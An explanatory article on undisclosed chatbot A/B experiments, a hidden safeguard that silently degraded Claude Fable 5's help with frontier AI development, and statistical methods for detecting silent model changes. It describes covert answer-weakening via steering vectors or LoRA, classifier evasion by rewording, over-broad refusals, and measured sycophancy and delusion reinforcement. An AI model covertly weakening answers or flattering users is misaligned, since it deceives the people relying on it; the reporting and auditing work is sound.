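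The provider also needs a metric, such as users' ratings or the share of people who return within two weeks. Detecting small effects requires many users. If about 60% of people normally return, an experiment needs roughly 38,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a change of one percentage point. Detecting a change of half a point requires four times as many.

*Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) describes how Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn ran such experiments on websites and office software. A company might show a change to 1% of users, then 5%, then 10%, and the first results could arrive within minutes, soon enough to stop a disastrous version. The software calculated more than 1,000 metrics for each experiment, but the decision depended on one or a few. Finding out whether paying customers stay takes a long time, so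 companies usually relied on signs they could measure within a few weeks.

Kohavi and colleagues consider people coming back more often to be strong evidence that a change is useful. This evidence is weaker for a chatbot, since people may return for better answers or for flattery. OpenAI's user trial before the April 2025 sycophancy update looked good, probably because the chatbot flattered users.

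### Ten flags and 1,024 versions

Companies seldom run one experiment at a time. A visitor to Bing, Google or LinkedIn in 2020 was in tens of experiments at once, because the companies didn't have enough users to limit each person to one.

Ten independent flags, each either on or off, give 2¹⁰ or 1,024 possible versions of a product. How many people get the version with every flag off depends on how widely the provider has spread each change:

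| Share of users who get each change | Share who get none of the ten |
|---|---|
| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 50% | 0.1% |

If all ten flags changed the system prompt and each was on for half of the users, a published prompt without those changes would match what about one user in 1,000 was getting. If each flag was on for only a small share of users, the published prompt would still be accurate for most people. Many flags don't change the prompt at all, and a reader of the published prompt can't tell which case applies.

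### How the 2026 experiments came to light

In March 2026 a developer building a tool to display Claude Code's plans found an experiment called tengu_pewter_ledger inside the program. It concerned plan mode, in which Claude Code writes a plan for the user to approve or reject before it writes any code. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users*, the experiment had four versions: null, trim, cut and cap. The "cap" version limited plans to 40 lines and banned background sections. If a plan was too long, the model was to "delete prose, not file paths". When a user left plan mode, the program logged the plan's length, the user's decision and which version the user had.

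AI Productivity inferred that Anthropic was testing how much it could remove before users objected. The logged data could also serve a more innocent purpose, such as finding out whether shorter plans save reading time. Approval is a poor measure of a plan's quality, because a shorter plan gives the user less to object to. A programmer might reject a full plan after reading that Claude had misunderstood the database, but approve a shorter one that didn't reveal the mistake.

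The account is second-hand, but it is specific enough for other users to check in their own copies of the program. An experiment that runs entirely on a provider's servers would leave users no file to inspect.

The next experiment became public by mistake. On 21 April, Anthropic removed Claude Code from the $20 Pro plan on its pricing page without any announcement, so the cheapest plan listed as including it cost $100 a month. Zitron (2026) recorded in *Anthropic (Briefly) Removes Claude Code From $20-A-Month "Pro" Subscription Plan* that the support documents also changed, from "your Pro or Max Plan" to Max alone. After an outcry, Anthropic's head of growth, Amol Avasare, wrote on X that this was a small test on about 2% of new individual signups and that existing subscribers would keep what they had.

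Willison (2026), in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?*, did not believe that the test covered only one new customer in 50, because everyone he had talked to was seeing the new pricing page. Avasare then said the company should not have changed the public page and documents for the test, and Anthropic restored them within hours. Until then, the pricing page was wrong for new customers outside the test.

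It is less clear when the experiment itself ended. The Decoder's *Anthropic manager hints that Pro and Max plans are outgrown* reported that Anthropic had reversed the change, but Avasare mentioned reversing only the page and the documents, and Willison suspected that the test was still running where the public could not see it. Willison objected most to the uncertainty, because he teaches people to use Claude Code and could not plan a course around a tool whose minimum price might rise fivefold.

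In August a ChatGPT Plus subscriber who had used up the weekly allowance saw a button to reset it for $8. OpenAI had not announced the option. A spokesperson confirmed to Business Insider that the company was exploring ways for some users to buy more usage, according to Srugim's *OpenAI בוחנת תשלום נוסף למנויים ב-ChatGPT Plus*.

Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Testing Web Results, See More & Other Search Results Formats* collected sightings of several new layouts for ChatGPT's search results in November. One showed only web results, and another put an AI answer above them with a "See more" button. The reporter could not reproduce any of the layouts and had earlier thought one was a bug. Failing to reproduce a layout proves little, because it could have been a bug that OpenAI had fixed, or the reporter could have been in a group that wasn't shown it.

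### A trial announced in advance

OpenAI gave more notice when it began merging ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes. Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT ha iniziato a unire Chat e Work, nonostante i feedback* reported that OpenAI told users about the merger early in November, and that its support page warned that a small group might see the new usage rules before December. On 24 November Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the product, announced on X that the trial was starting with a small group of Pro subscribers. In April he had responded to Anthropic's pricing test by promising that OpenAI would consult users well ahead of important changes. OpenAI went ahead with the merger trial despite heavy criticism of the plan.

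NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT's Big Change* reports that Plus, Pro and Business subscribers would get a single allowance covering both ChatGPT and Codex from December, while chats with the Instant model would stay unlimited. The trial also seems to have changed how ChatGPT talks. One subscriber complained on Reddit that "every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone" and that ChatGPT now constantly offered options in casual chats, according to TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’*.

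This subscriber knew what had happened and when. If the trial had been unannounced, they might have spent days rewriting custom instructions or deleting memories. But even an announced trial can leave the cause unclear if it changes several things at once. Another user blamed the model, GPT-6.2 Sol. TechRadar reported that people in the trial could get the old style back by choosing "Latest" in the model menu, which suggests that the default model or its instructions caused the change, rather than the merged screen.

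Sottiaux said the purpose of the trial was to gather feedback. It was also a true A/B experiment only if OpenAI assigned people at random and compared them with subscribers who kept the old version, though this makes little difference to a person whose chatbot has changed.

### The Facebook experiment

Companies and researchers had argued about undisclosed experiments long before chatbots. For one week in January 2012, Facebook's software showed one group of users fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and another group fewer containing negative words. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported the results for 689,003 people.

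Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly more negative words, and users who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly more positive ones. The researchers concluded that emotions spread through social networks without people being aware of it. But the words in a post are only a rough guide to the writer's mood, since someone might tone down good news when friends seem gloomy. Even a very small effect can be clearly distinguishable from chance in a sample this large.

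The paper caused an uproar. *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, identifies two main complaints: participants had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms of service, and no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the ethics of the study. PNAS, the journal that published the paper, responded with a rare expression of concern. Chow's *Journal Addresses Uproar Over Facebook Emotion Study* quotes the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, who wrote that Facebook's practices might have been "not fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent". He also wrote that federal rules did not stop the researchers from using data that Facebook had collected.

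Those rules, known as the Common Rule, govern almost all academic research on people in the United States. In *Protecting human research participants in the age of big data*, Fiske and Hauser contrasted such research with commerce, where experiments are "ubiquitous and invisible" and users have no protection beyond agreements they typically don't read.

The Common Rule covers work designed to produce generalizable knowledge. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed Consent in Social Media Research* (2014) points out that Facebook could have manipulated users' emotions for a purely internal purpose without causing this controversy. Facebook got into trouble because it asked a scientific question and published the answer. On this reading, a chatbot provider that tests a warmer personality on 700,000 people solely to choose a default is not doing regulated research, and it has a reason to keep what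 it learns about their moods private.

### Should users be told?

The main scientific argument for not telling users about an experiment is that people behave differently when they know they are being studied, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes an experiment that allowed for this. One group of state legislators received a letter warning them that fact-checkers might expose false statements, a second received no letter, and a third received a neutral letter saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements. The neutral letter allowed the researchers to separate the effect of the warning from the effect of being studied.

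A chatbot user who learns that she has a new, shorter planning prompt will probably look for missing details and find some. This is a reason only to avoid telling her which version she has during the test. A provider could still tell everyone that it was testing plan length, because both groups would know the same amount and the comparison between them would remain fair.

A more practical objection to listing every experiment is that there are too many. Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft were running more than 20,000 a year by 2020, which would have added about 55 entries a day. Many were trivial, like Google's comparison of 41 shades of blue. About two-thirds of ideas failed to improve the metric they were meant to improve, and 80–90% failed for well-developed products such as search engines, so most entries would have described changes that nearly all users never got.

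Some of the hostility to experiments may also be inconsistent. Michelle Meyer, an ethicist who answered the critics of the Facebook study, later worked with colleagues to describe an "A/B illusion", in which people object to a random comparison of two policies though they would accept either one if an organization applied it to everyone. Mazar and colleagues ran further studies and concluded that this aversion is neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that Mazar's direct repetition of the original study had reproduced it perfectly, and that the six other studies had changed the scenarios.

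Meyer's point is a good defense of testing, because a provider that gives an untested change to everyone exposes more people to it and learns less. But it does not settle whether the provider should tell users about the test, and it applies only when both versions are acceptable and nobody knows which is better. Removing a feature from a $20 plan does not meet that condition, since the customers who lose the feature clearly get less for their money.

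People also rely on chatbots in ways they don't rely on the color of a link. Programmers use the plan in Claude Code to check what it will do before it acts, so a test that shortens the plan also changes how much they can check. AI Productivity noted that users were not notified and could not opt out, and that plan length could have been a setting.

Tests that involve users' wellbeing are the hardest to defend without disclosure. In September 2025, OpenAI was testing a router that moved emotional conversations to another model, and some of the users affected must have been in a fragile state. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* considers most A/B tests low in risk, but advises researchers working on sensitive topics to get consent, or to inform participants afterwards if telling them earlier would spoil the result. The Hawthorne effect doesn't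 prevent a provider from informing users afterwards, because the data have already been collected.

### Faults and complaints that don't match

Experiments also make faults harder to find. An unrelated internal experiment at Anthropic helped hide the bug that erased Claude's reasoning in spring 2026.

Changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. In an example from Kohavi and colleagues, two experiments on a shopping site each add a line of text above the "buy" button. Customers who get both lines have to scroll down to find the button, and sales fall. The companies sometimes tested every pair of experiments nightly and found that unexpected interactions were rare.

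Interactions between experiments may be more common in chatbots than in other software, because one model reads all the added text together. An instruction to keep replies short could conflict with a new tool's instruction to explain every step. Ten experiment flags form 45 pairs, which software can check overnight, but they also form 120 groups of three.

Suppose a fault appears only when two flags are both on, and each flag is on for 10% of users. One user in 100 has the fault. If 50 employees try the product with randomly assigned flags, there is about a 60% chance that none of them will see it. They may then honestly respond to complaints by saying that everything works.

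Users who compare their experiences have the same difficulty. With ten flags that each reach 5% of users, the chance that two people have identical settings is about 37%. If one experimental version is clearly worse and 5% of users have it, a forum thread with 20 participants will include one such person on average, and the other 19 may advise that person to write better prompts. A company measuring whether Claude Code makes its programmers faster could unknowingly average over several versions of the tool, and could get a different result the next month because the experiments had changed.

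## June 2026: a safeguard designed to be invisible

An A/B experiment can go unnoticed simply because the provider never mentions it. In June 2026, Anthropic released a model with a safeguard it had designed to take effect without users noticing.

The model was Claude Fable 5, released on Tuesday 9 June. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but comes with extra classifiers to prevent misuse. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using Claude's answers to train a competing model) would go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic promised to tell users every time this happened.

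Anthropic did not mention a fourth safeguard in the announcement, but described it on page 13 of the model's 319-page system card. It applied to requests for help with "frontier LLM development", or building the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples included designing AI chips and writing the software that spreads training over many of them. Fable 5 would still answer such requests itself, but less effectively, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic has since replaced this passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

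### Three ways to weaken an answer

Anthropic named three methods as examples and did not say which it had put into service.

Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. The software might rewrite a request to make it vaguer, or add an instruction to answer only in general terms.

Steering vectors leave the text alone and change the model's internal calculations. While a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers. Engineers can record these lists for two contrasting sets of text, such as expert and superficial answers about chip design, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a steering vector, which the software can add while the model writes a reply:

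new internal state = original internal state + strength × steering vector

At a strength of zero, the model behaves normally. At a higher strength, its answers should become more superficial.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of add-on weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. In a common version called LoRA, the add-on for a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights could be, for example, two thin blocks of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. The software multiplies the thin blocks to get a block of the original size, then adds the result to the original weights. The add-on has only 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the original block, so a server can keep it ready and apply it just to flagged requests.

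All three would leave the model's name and published system prompt unchanged. Weakening one skill without affecting others is also difficult. Anthropic disclosed in its revised *System Card* (2026) that early prototypes of the safeguard had caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning. The company expected the launched version to have little effect on anything except frontier development.

### Disclosing a safeguard and reporting its use

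Anthropic had disclosed that the safeguard existed, but would not tell users when the safeguard acted on their requests. Suppose a graduate student asks Fable 5 for code that splits a training job across eight chips, and the code runs slowly. If she has read page 13, she knows that Anthropic might have weakened the answer. But she can't tell whether the code is slow for that reason, because the problem was hard, or because her request was unclear.

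Some reports blurred this distinction. The system card disclosed the restriction, and the original safeguard did not switch models, but Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* said that the documentation had not disclosed the restriction and that Fable 5 quietly sent requests to a lesser model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, made the same mistake about switching. Fallbacks for biosecurity-related requests came with a notice from the start, as Goldman (2026) correctly reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, but Tech Jack Solutions claimed that these had also been silent.

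The 0.03% estimate means about 300 requests in every million, but these could be concentrated among a few customers. If all of them came from 0.1% of organizations, and those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would weaken the responses to 30% of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, the figure would be 3%. In either case, those organizations might receive weakened responses every day without knowing it.

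### The critics' case

The backlash began within hours of the launch because people had read about the safeguard in the card, not because anyone had detected it in use. Without that disclosure, the public might not have found out for a long time, if ever.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, set out his objections in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted Anthropic's right to openly restrict cybersecurity and biology, even with oversensitive filters. But he called a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me" misaligned, and he no longer felt he could trust Fable 5 for his own work. He asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, as it did in other fields.

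Hidden weakening could also corrupt research. If someone uses Fable 5 to program two training methods and the safeguard acts on only one, the comparison may favor the wrong method, and the mistake could be published. Similarly, a low benchmark score might reflect either the model's ability or the safeguard. Critics worried that academics would be unable to test the model properly, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

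Visible fallbacks complicate testing too. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, and that even professional testers could not easily tell which model they were getting. But a tester who has a record of each fallback can count them and account for them when reporting the score. Anthropic did so in the card, where Fable 5 scores slightly below Mythos 5 on some tests because Opus 4.8 answered some of the questions.

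mkotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, compared the cost of mistakes. Someone who gets a refusal by mistake can find another way to do the job, but someone who gets a quietly weakened answer may blame their own data or prompt. Mistakes were likely because small and large projects use the same techniques for distributed training, so a classifier can't easily tell from the code whether it is for a frontier model.

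This is also why the damage to trust extended far beyond 0.03% of requests. Anyone who got an odd answer about machine learning had reason to suspect sabotage, and Anthropic had given them no way to rule it out.

Other objections were about who could use the model and for what. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the hidden weakening "shockingly hostile" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, a complaint that a notice would not resolve.

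### The reversal and Anthropic's reasons

Late on Wednesday 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson told reporters, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and apologized.

Anthropic explained on its X account for developers why it had originally made the safeguard invisible, and *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the explanation. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic believed it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

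Suppose a classifier misses 5% of reworded versions of a forbidden request. If a notice appears whenever the classifier acts, an attacker can keep rewording the request until no notice appears, which takes about 20 attempts on average, and then trust that answer. Without notices, the attacker has 20 answers and must work out which one is sound, perhaps by running each on expensive chips. A provider that shows notices therefore has to catch many more wordings to withstand the attack, and this produces more false alarms.

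Anthropic had separate reasons for restricting these requests at all. In the card, it said it was concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but the terms alone would not stop people willing to break them. The company also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimize their chips and erode the advantage of the United States and its allies.

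On 11 June Anthropic replaced the passage in the system card and recorded the change in the card's changelog. The new safeguard blocks a flagged request, and what follows depends on how the person is using Claude:

| Where | Who answers | How the user or developer can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's apps | The latest Opus model, at first Opus 4.8 | A notice, and a label naming the model |
| API, by default | Nobody | A refusal reason with a category that software can read |
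| API, if the developer chooses fallback | A designated second model | A record of the fallback in the response |
| Some other Claude interfaces | The latest Opus model | An event in the session's record |

Developers still have to look for the refusal reason. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a blocked API request returns code 200, which normally means success on the web. A program that checks only for error codes could miss the refusal.

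Shortly after the new arrangement started, Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June because of a US government export control directive. It later brought Fable 5 back with updated safeguards, which it describes in *Redeploying Fable 5*.

Lambert welcomed the quick change but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust. Willison was glad that the safeguard would no longer be hidden, though he wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

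### The price in false positives

Anthropic warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Fable 5's visible safeguards were already broad enough to catch harmless questions. The day after launch, a writer for Understanding AI asked the model "What is protein?" and triggered a downgrade. Soon afterwards, the same question worked normally.

Anthropic had reported that the visible safeguards acted in fewer than 5% of sessions. The 0.03% for the hidden safeguard is a share of traffic rather than of sessions, so the two figures are hard to compare. A single session can include dozens of requests, so the difference in how often the safeguards acted was probably smaller than the gap between the figures.

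Anthropic reports on its current help page that as of September its false positive rates were lowest for the classifiers on biology, distillation and frontier development, but it gives no figures. The ranking depends on what Anthropic counts as a mistake. The biology classifier intentionally covers a large fraction of questions with both beneficial and harmful uses, so Anthropic may count blocking a legitimate virologist's question as correct. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research, even after an update in August.

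False positives can also cost money. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for requests that these three classifiers block before Claude has written anything. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 1,000 probes of 2,000 tokens each would cost $20. This would hardly deter a rival AI company, though much longer probes would cost more.

### Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5

The visible safeguard also applies to Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic says it targets a narrow set of tasks, including distributed training infrastructure, chip design and writing kernels (small programs that run calculations on a chip) for certain non-standard chips. Fable 5.1 is meant to block the same risky cybersecurity exchanges as Fable 5, but Anthropic lets it look for vulnerabilities in source code.

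According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 has similar classifiers for frontier development. When these flag a request, the conversation falls back to Opus 5, which has no classifiers for that subject. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning are blocked without a fallback.

Users of all these models can turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. The classifiers also check memory, files and search results, so something the user did not type may trigger a notice. Users will know that the model changed, but may still have to work out why.

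### How much of the argument survives

Anthropic was right that notices help attackers, which matters most when one success could be catastrophic, as with a biological weapon. But it had chosen visible safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and hidden the one for a risk whose severity it was unsure of. If secrecy had been essential to preventing serious misuse, biology and cybersecurity would have needed it first.

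Visible safeguards can also withstand a lot of probing. Anthropic reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing in an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic achieved this robustness by using broad filters that many biologists found obstructive.

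The reversal weakens the claim that Anthropic needed secrecy to release Fable 5 quickly, since the company announced a visible alternative less than two days after launch. It could reuse the fallback system it had already built for other subjects. The quick change doesn't prove that the visible safeguard was as precise as the hidden one or as hard to evade.

Secrecy would also have been least effective against the rivals that most worried Anthropic. Once the company had disclosed the safeguard, a well-funded laboratory could have given Fable 5 and other models the same engineering problems and compared the results. A student with one slow program could not have afforded to do that.

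A provider can keep its detection methods secret without deliberately weakening anyone's answers. It can withhold the classifier's threshold and examples, look for suspicious patterns across many requests, and close accounts after a review. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks of this kind, and told customers so at launch.

A secretly flawed answer is easiest to justify when investigators have already identified the user as someone trying to build a weapon. A refusal would send him elsewhere, while a plausible but useless plan might waste months of his time. An automatic classifier can't identify people with that certainty, and most of those it flags may be innocent. A refusal would delay a vaccine researcher's work, but a subtly wrong protocol could ruin her experiment or hurt someone.

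## How outsiders detect undisclosed changes

A chatbot asked the same questions on two dates will give somewhat different answers even if nothing has changed. To detect a change, a tester has to decide whether a system with the same probability of giving each answer on both dates could plausibly have produced both sets of answers. Statisticians call this a two-sample problem.

### How many answers a test needs

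Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question half the time, and a change raises the share to 60%. A tester asks the question n times on a date before the change and n times on a date after it, then subtracts one share of yeses from the other. If the true shares are p and q, this difference typically varies by chance by about one standard error, which is √([p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ n).

Testers commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, which means ignoring any difference smaller than 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of clearing that bar, the true change has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Solving for n gives:

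n = 2.8² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

| Change in the probability of an answer | Queries needed on each date, about |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 17 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 385 |
| 0.5 to 0.55 | 1,560 |
| 0.004 to 0.009 | 4,000 |

When a small change to a chatbot raises the frequency of one answer to a question from 50% to 90%, a tester can detect it with less than a twentieth of the queries needed to detect a rise to 60%. Most of the progress since 2023 has come from finding questions this sensitive or getting more information from each query.

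Frequent checking also produces many false alarms. A tester who ran a test every hour at the 5% significance level would get about 438 false alarms a year from a model that never changed.

The 2023 study of GPT-4 used benchmark questions, which are expensive to repeat. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes DailyBench, a project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day. The project cost $5 a day and ended after 40 days.

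### Comparing whole replies

Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a cheaper approach, Model Equality Testing. The tester sends the same prompts to two services, or to one service on two dates, and collects several replies to each prompt. Software compares the replies in pairs and counts the positions at which they differ. If the same model wrote all the replies, those from different services or dates should be about as similar as those from the same service and date.

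The software tests whether a gap between the groups is due to chance by shuffling the replies into two new groups many times and measuring the gap each time. If only 2% of the shuffles produce a gap as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Two of the later methods, log-probability tracking and *Stability Monitor*, also use this procedure, which is called a permutation test. Model Equality Testing needs only the text of the replies, and it flagged some public services whose replies differed from those produced by the released weights of the models they claimed to run.

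*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents another way to check such claims. The tester needs a copy of the model, so the method works only for open-weight models, whose developers release the weights. For each prompt, the tester gets one reply from the service and generates many on the local copy. Software then scores each reply by how low its tokens tend to rank in the local copy's list of likely next tokens.

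If the service runs the same model, its reply's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the local scores, so over many prompts the percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 1. If it runs a damaged copy that chooses unlikely words too often, the percentiles will cluster at one end.

A dishonest provider could recognize test requests and send them to the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues made this harder by using prompts that look like ordinary traffic and sending each one only once. With the same number of requests, their test detected quantized models, hidden jailbreak prompts, fine-tuning and substituted models better than the older method. On five models behind commercial APIs, its results closely matched those of other tests.

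Outsiders who find a mismatch with the local copy can't tell when it began, since the service may have run a quantized model from the first day. They also can't use this method to check GPT or Claude models whose weights are private.

### Reading the probabilities behind a single token

A tester who sees only text learns one outcome per query, and so must repeat a query many times to estimate how likely each outcome is. Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. With these, the tester can see almost directly how likely the model is to produce each of those tokens.

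Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to each service and requested one token in return. They averaged each token's log probability over many requests, because the values vary with server load, and compared the averages from two periods. In a controlled test, they made 58 slightly altered versions of each of five small models and measured how often each method gave a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. Their method did so 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a set of 100 algebra questions and 67.0% for Model Equality Testing. Their method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but LoRA fine-tuning, which changes the weights much less, was difficult for every method to detect.

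The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (each is one model served by one provider) every hour for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they reported a change only when the difference rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them in open-weight models. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

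Nineteen OpenAI endpoints showed no detectable changes over a combined 6.9 years of observation. At the average rate across all providers, 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, they would have had about six. If changes happened independently, the chance of finding none would be roughly 0.3%. This supports OpenAI staff's claim that the company keeps its API models constant, although the high threshold for detecting a change could have hidden small ones.

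The method depends on log probabilities, which providers can withhold. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many APIs, returned them. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked the method's one-token requests there but not on OpenAI's own API.

### Questions on which the model is undecided

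*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get much of the same sensitivity from text alone by finding border inputs, which are prompts where two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied.

Suppose a model gives two tokens equal scores, and an update raises one score by 0.02. At a sampling temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.5%, and a tester would need about 157,000 queries before the update and the same number after it to detect the shift. At a temperature of 0.01, the probability rises to 88%, and about 20 queries each time are enough. If the tokens are not tied, a low temperature makes a small update harder to detect, because the model gives the same answer before and after it.

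Exact ties should be extremely rare, but rounding and the noise from other users' requests make near-ties behave like exact ties. To find border inputs, the software sends very short random prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keeps those that get different answers. It then samples each of the remaining prompts 50 times to establish a baseline. Each later check needs only three answers to each of five prompts. If a prompt that used to get two different answers now gets only one, the model has probably changed.

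In the most recent search, 73% of 131 endpoints had at least one border input among 1,000 prompts. Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints from an earlier search every day for 23 days, and eight showed lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to one with 14 billion.

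That is a much higher rate of change than in the log-probability study, about 2.4 per endpoint per year. But the two studies covered different services and used different thresholds, and 23 days is a short period, so the difference doesn't show that changes became more common.

### Fixed prompts and evidence that accumulates

A tester may have to find new border inputs after each change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called *Stability Monitor* that instead uses the same prompts for every model. It collects 800 short replies, turns each into a list of numbers that represents its content, and stores the lists together as a fingerprint. Every few hours it takes a new fingerprint and compares it with the first using a permutation test.

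The system adds up evidence over time, like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bets are at best fair, so the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. A tester can therefore check the running total after every fingerprint without accumulating hundreds of false alarms.

When Leshin and colleagues changed the model, its version, its serving software or its level of quantization on their own server, the next fingerprint revealed the change. They needed 18 hourly fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In November 2025 checks of commercial providers of the open-weight model Kimi K2, DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm almost every time, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered none.

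*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the fingerprint to five multiple-choice questions, such as picking a number at random. Each model picks some numbers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The researchers asked each question 50 times and compared the answer counts with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source. For the four models they examined most closely, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time.

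One test was designed for relays, which are resellers that pass requests to another company's API and may substitute a cheaper model. It was tried on trusted endpoints and not on suspect relays, so the results do not show how often relays substitute models. The same test could also compare one endpoint on two different dates.

These methods need different kinds of access, and the yearly cost of using them every hour varies enormously. The first three cost figures below assume GPT-4.1 prices:

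| Method | What the tester needs | Requests per hour | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text of replies | 25 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 1 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | Text and control of the temperature | 15 | $2.20 |
| Five multiple-choice questions | Text and a stored reference | 250 | $26–420, depending on the model |
| Stability Monitor | Text | 800 per fingerprint, every few hours | Not published |
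| Rank-based test | Text and a local copy of the model | One per prompt | Not published; includes running the local copy |

### The same model in the API and in ChatGPT

All of these methods test APIs. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether API results apply to the app. OpenAI said that some of its API aliases pointed to the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 in ChatGPT, so the API and the app should have behaved similarly.

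The researchers used the same personas and 14 opening messages for every interface. The messages covered conspiracy theories, signs of mania, pseudoscience and similar subjects. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who could be led into delusion. For the ChatGPT tests, student assistants copied every message by hand between Kimi K2 and the website, using temporary chats so that earlier conversations would not affect later ones. The researchers ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

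Two students graded every reply for four harmful behaviors and four helpful ones, giving each instance a strength from 1 to 3. A reply could contain several instances, so the average score per reply can exceed 3:

| Average score per reply | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviors | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
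| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All helpful behaviors | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse in the API than in ChatGPT, where it suggested outside help about 40 times as often. A researcher who tested only the API would have greatly overestimated how readily ChatGPT encouraged users' delusions.

GPT-5 looked somewhat better through the API than in the app, but both differences measured could be due to chance. The difference in harmful behavior is less than half its standard error, and the difference in helpful behavior is a little under twice its standard error.

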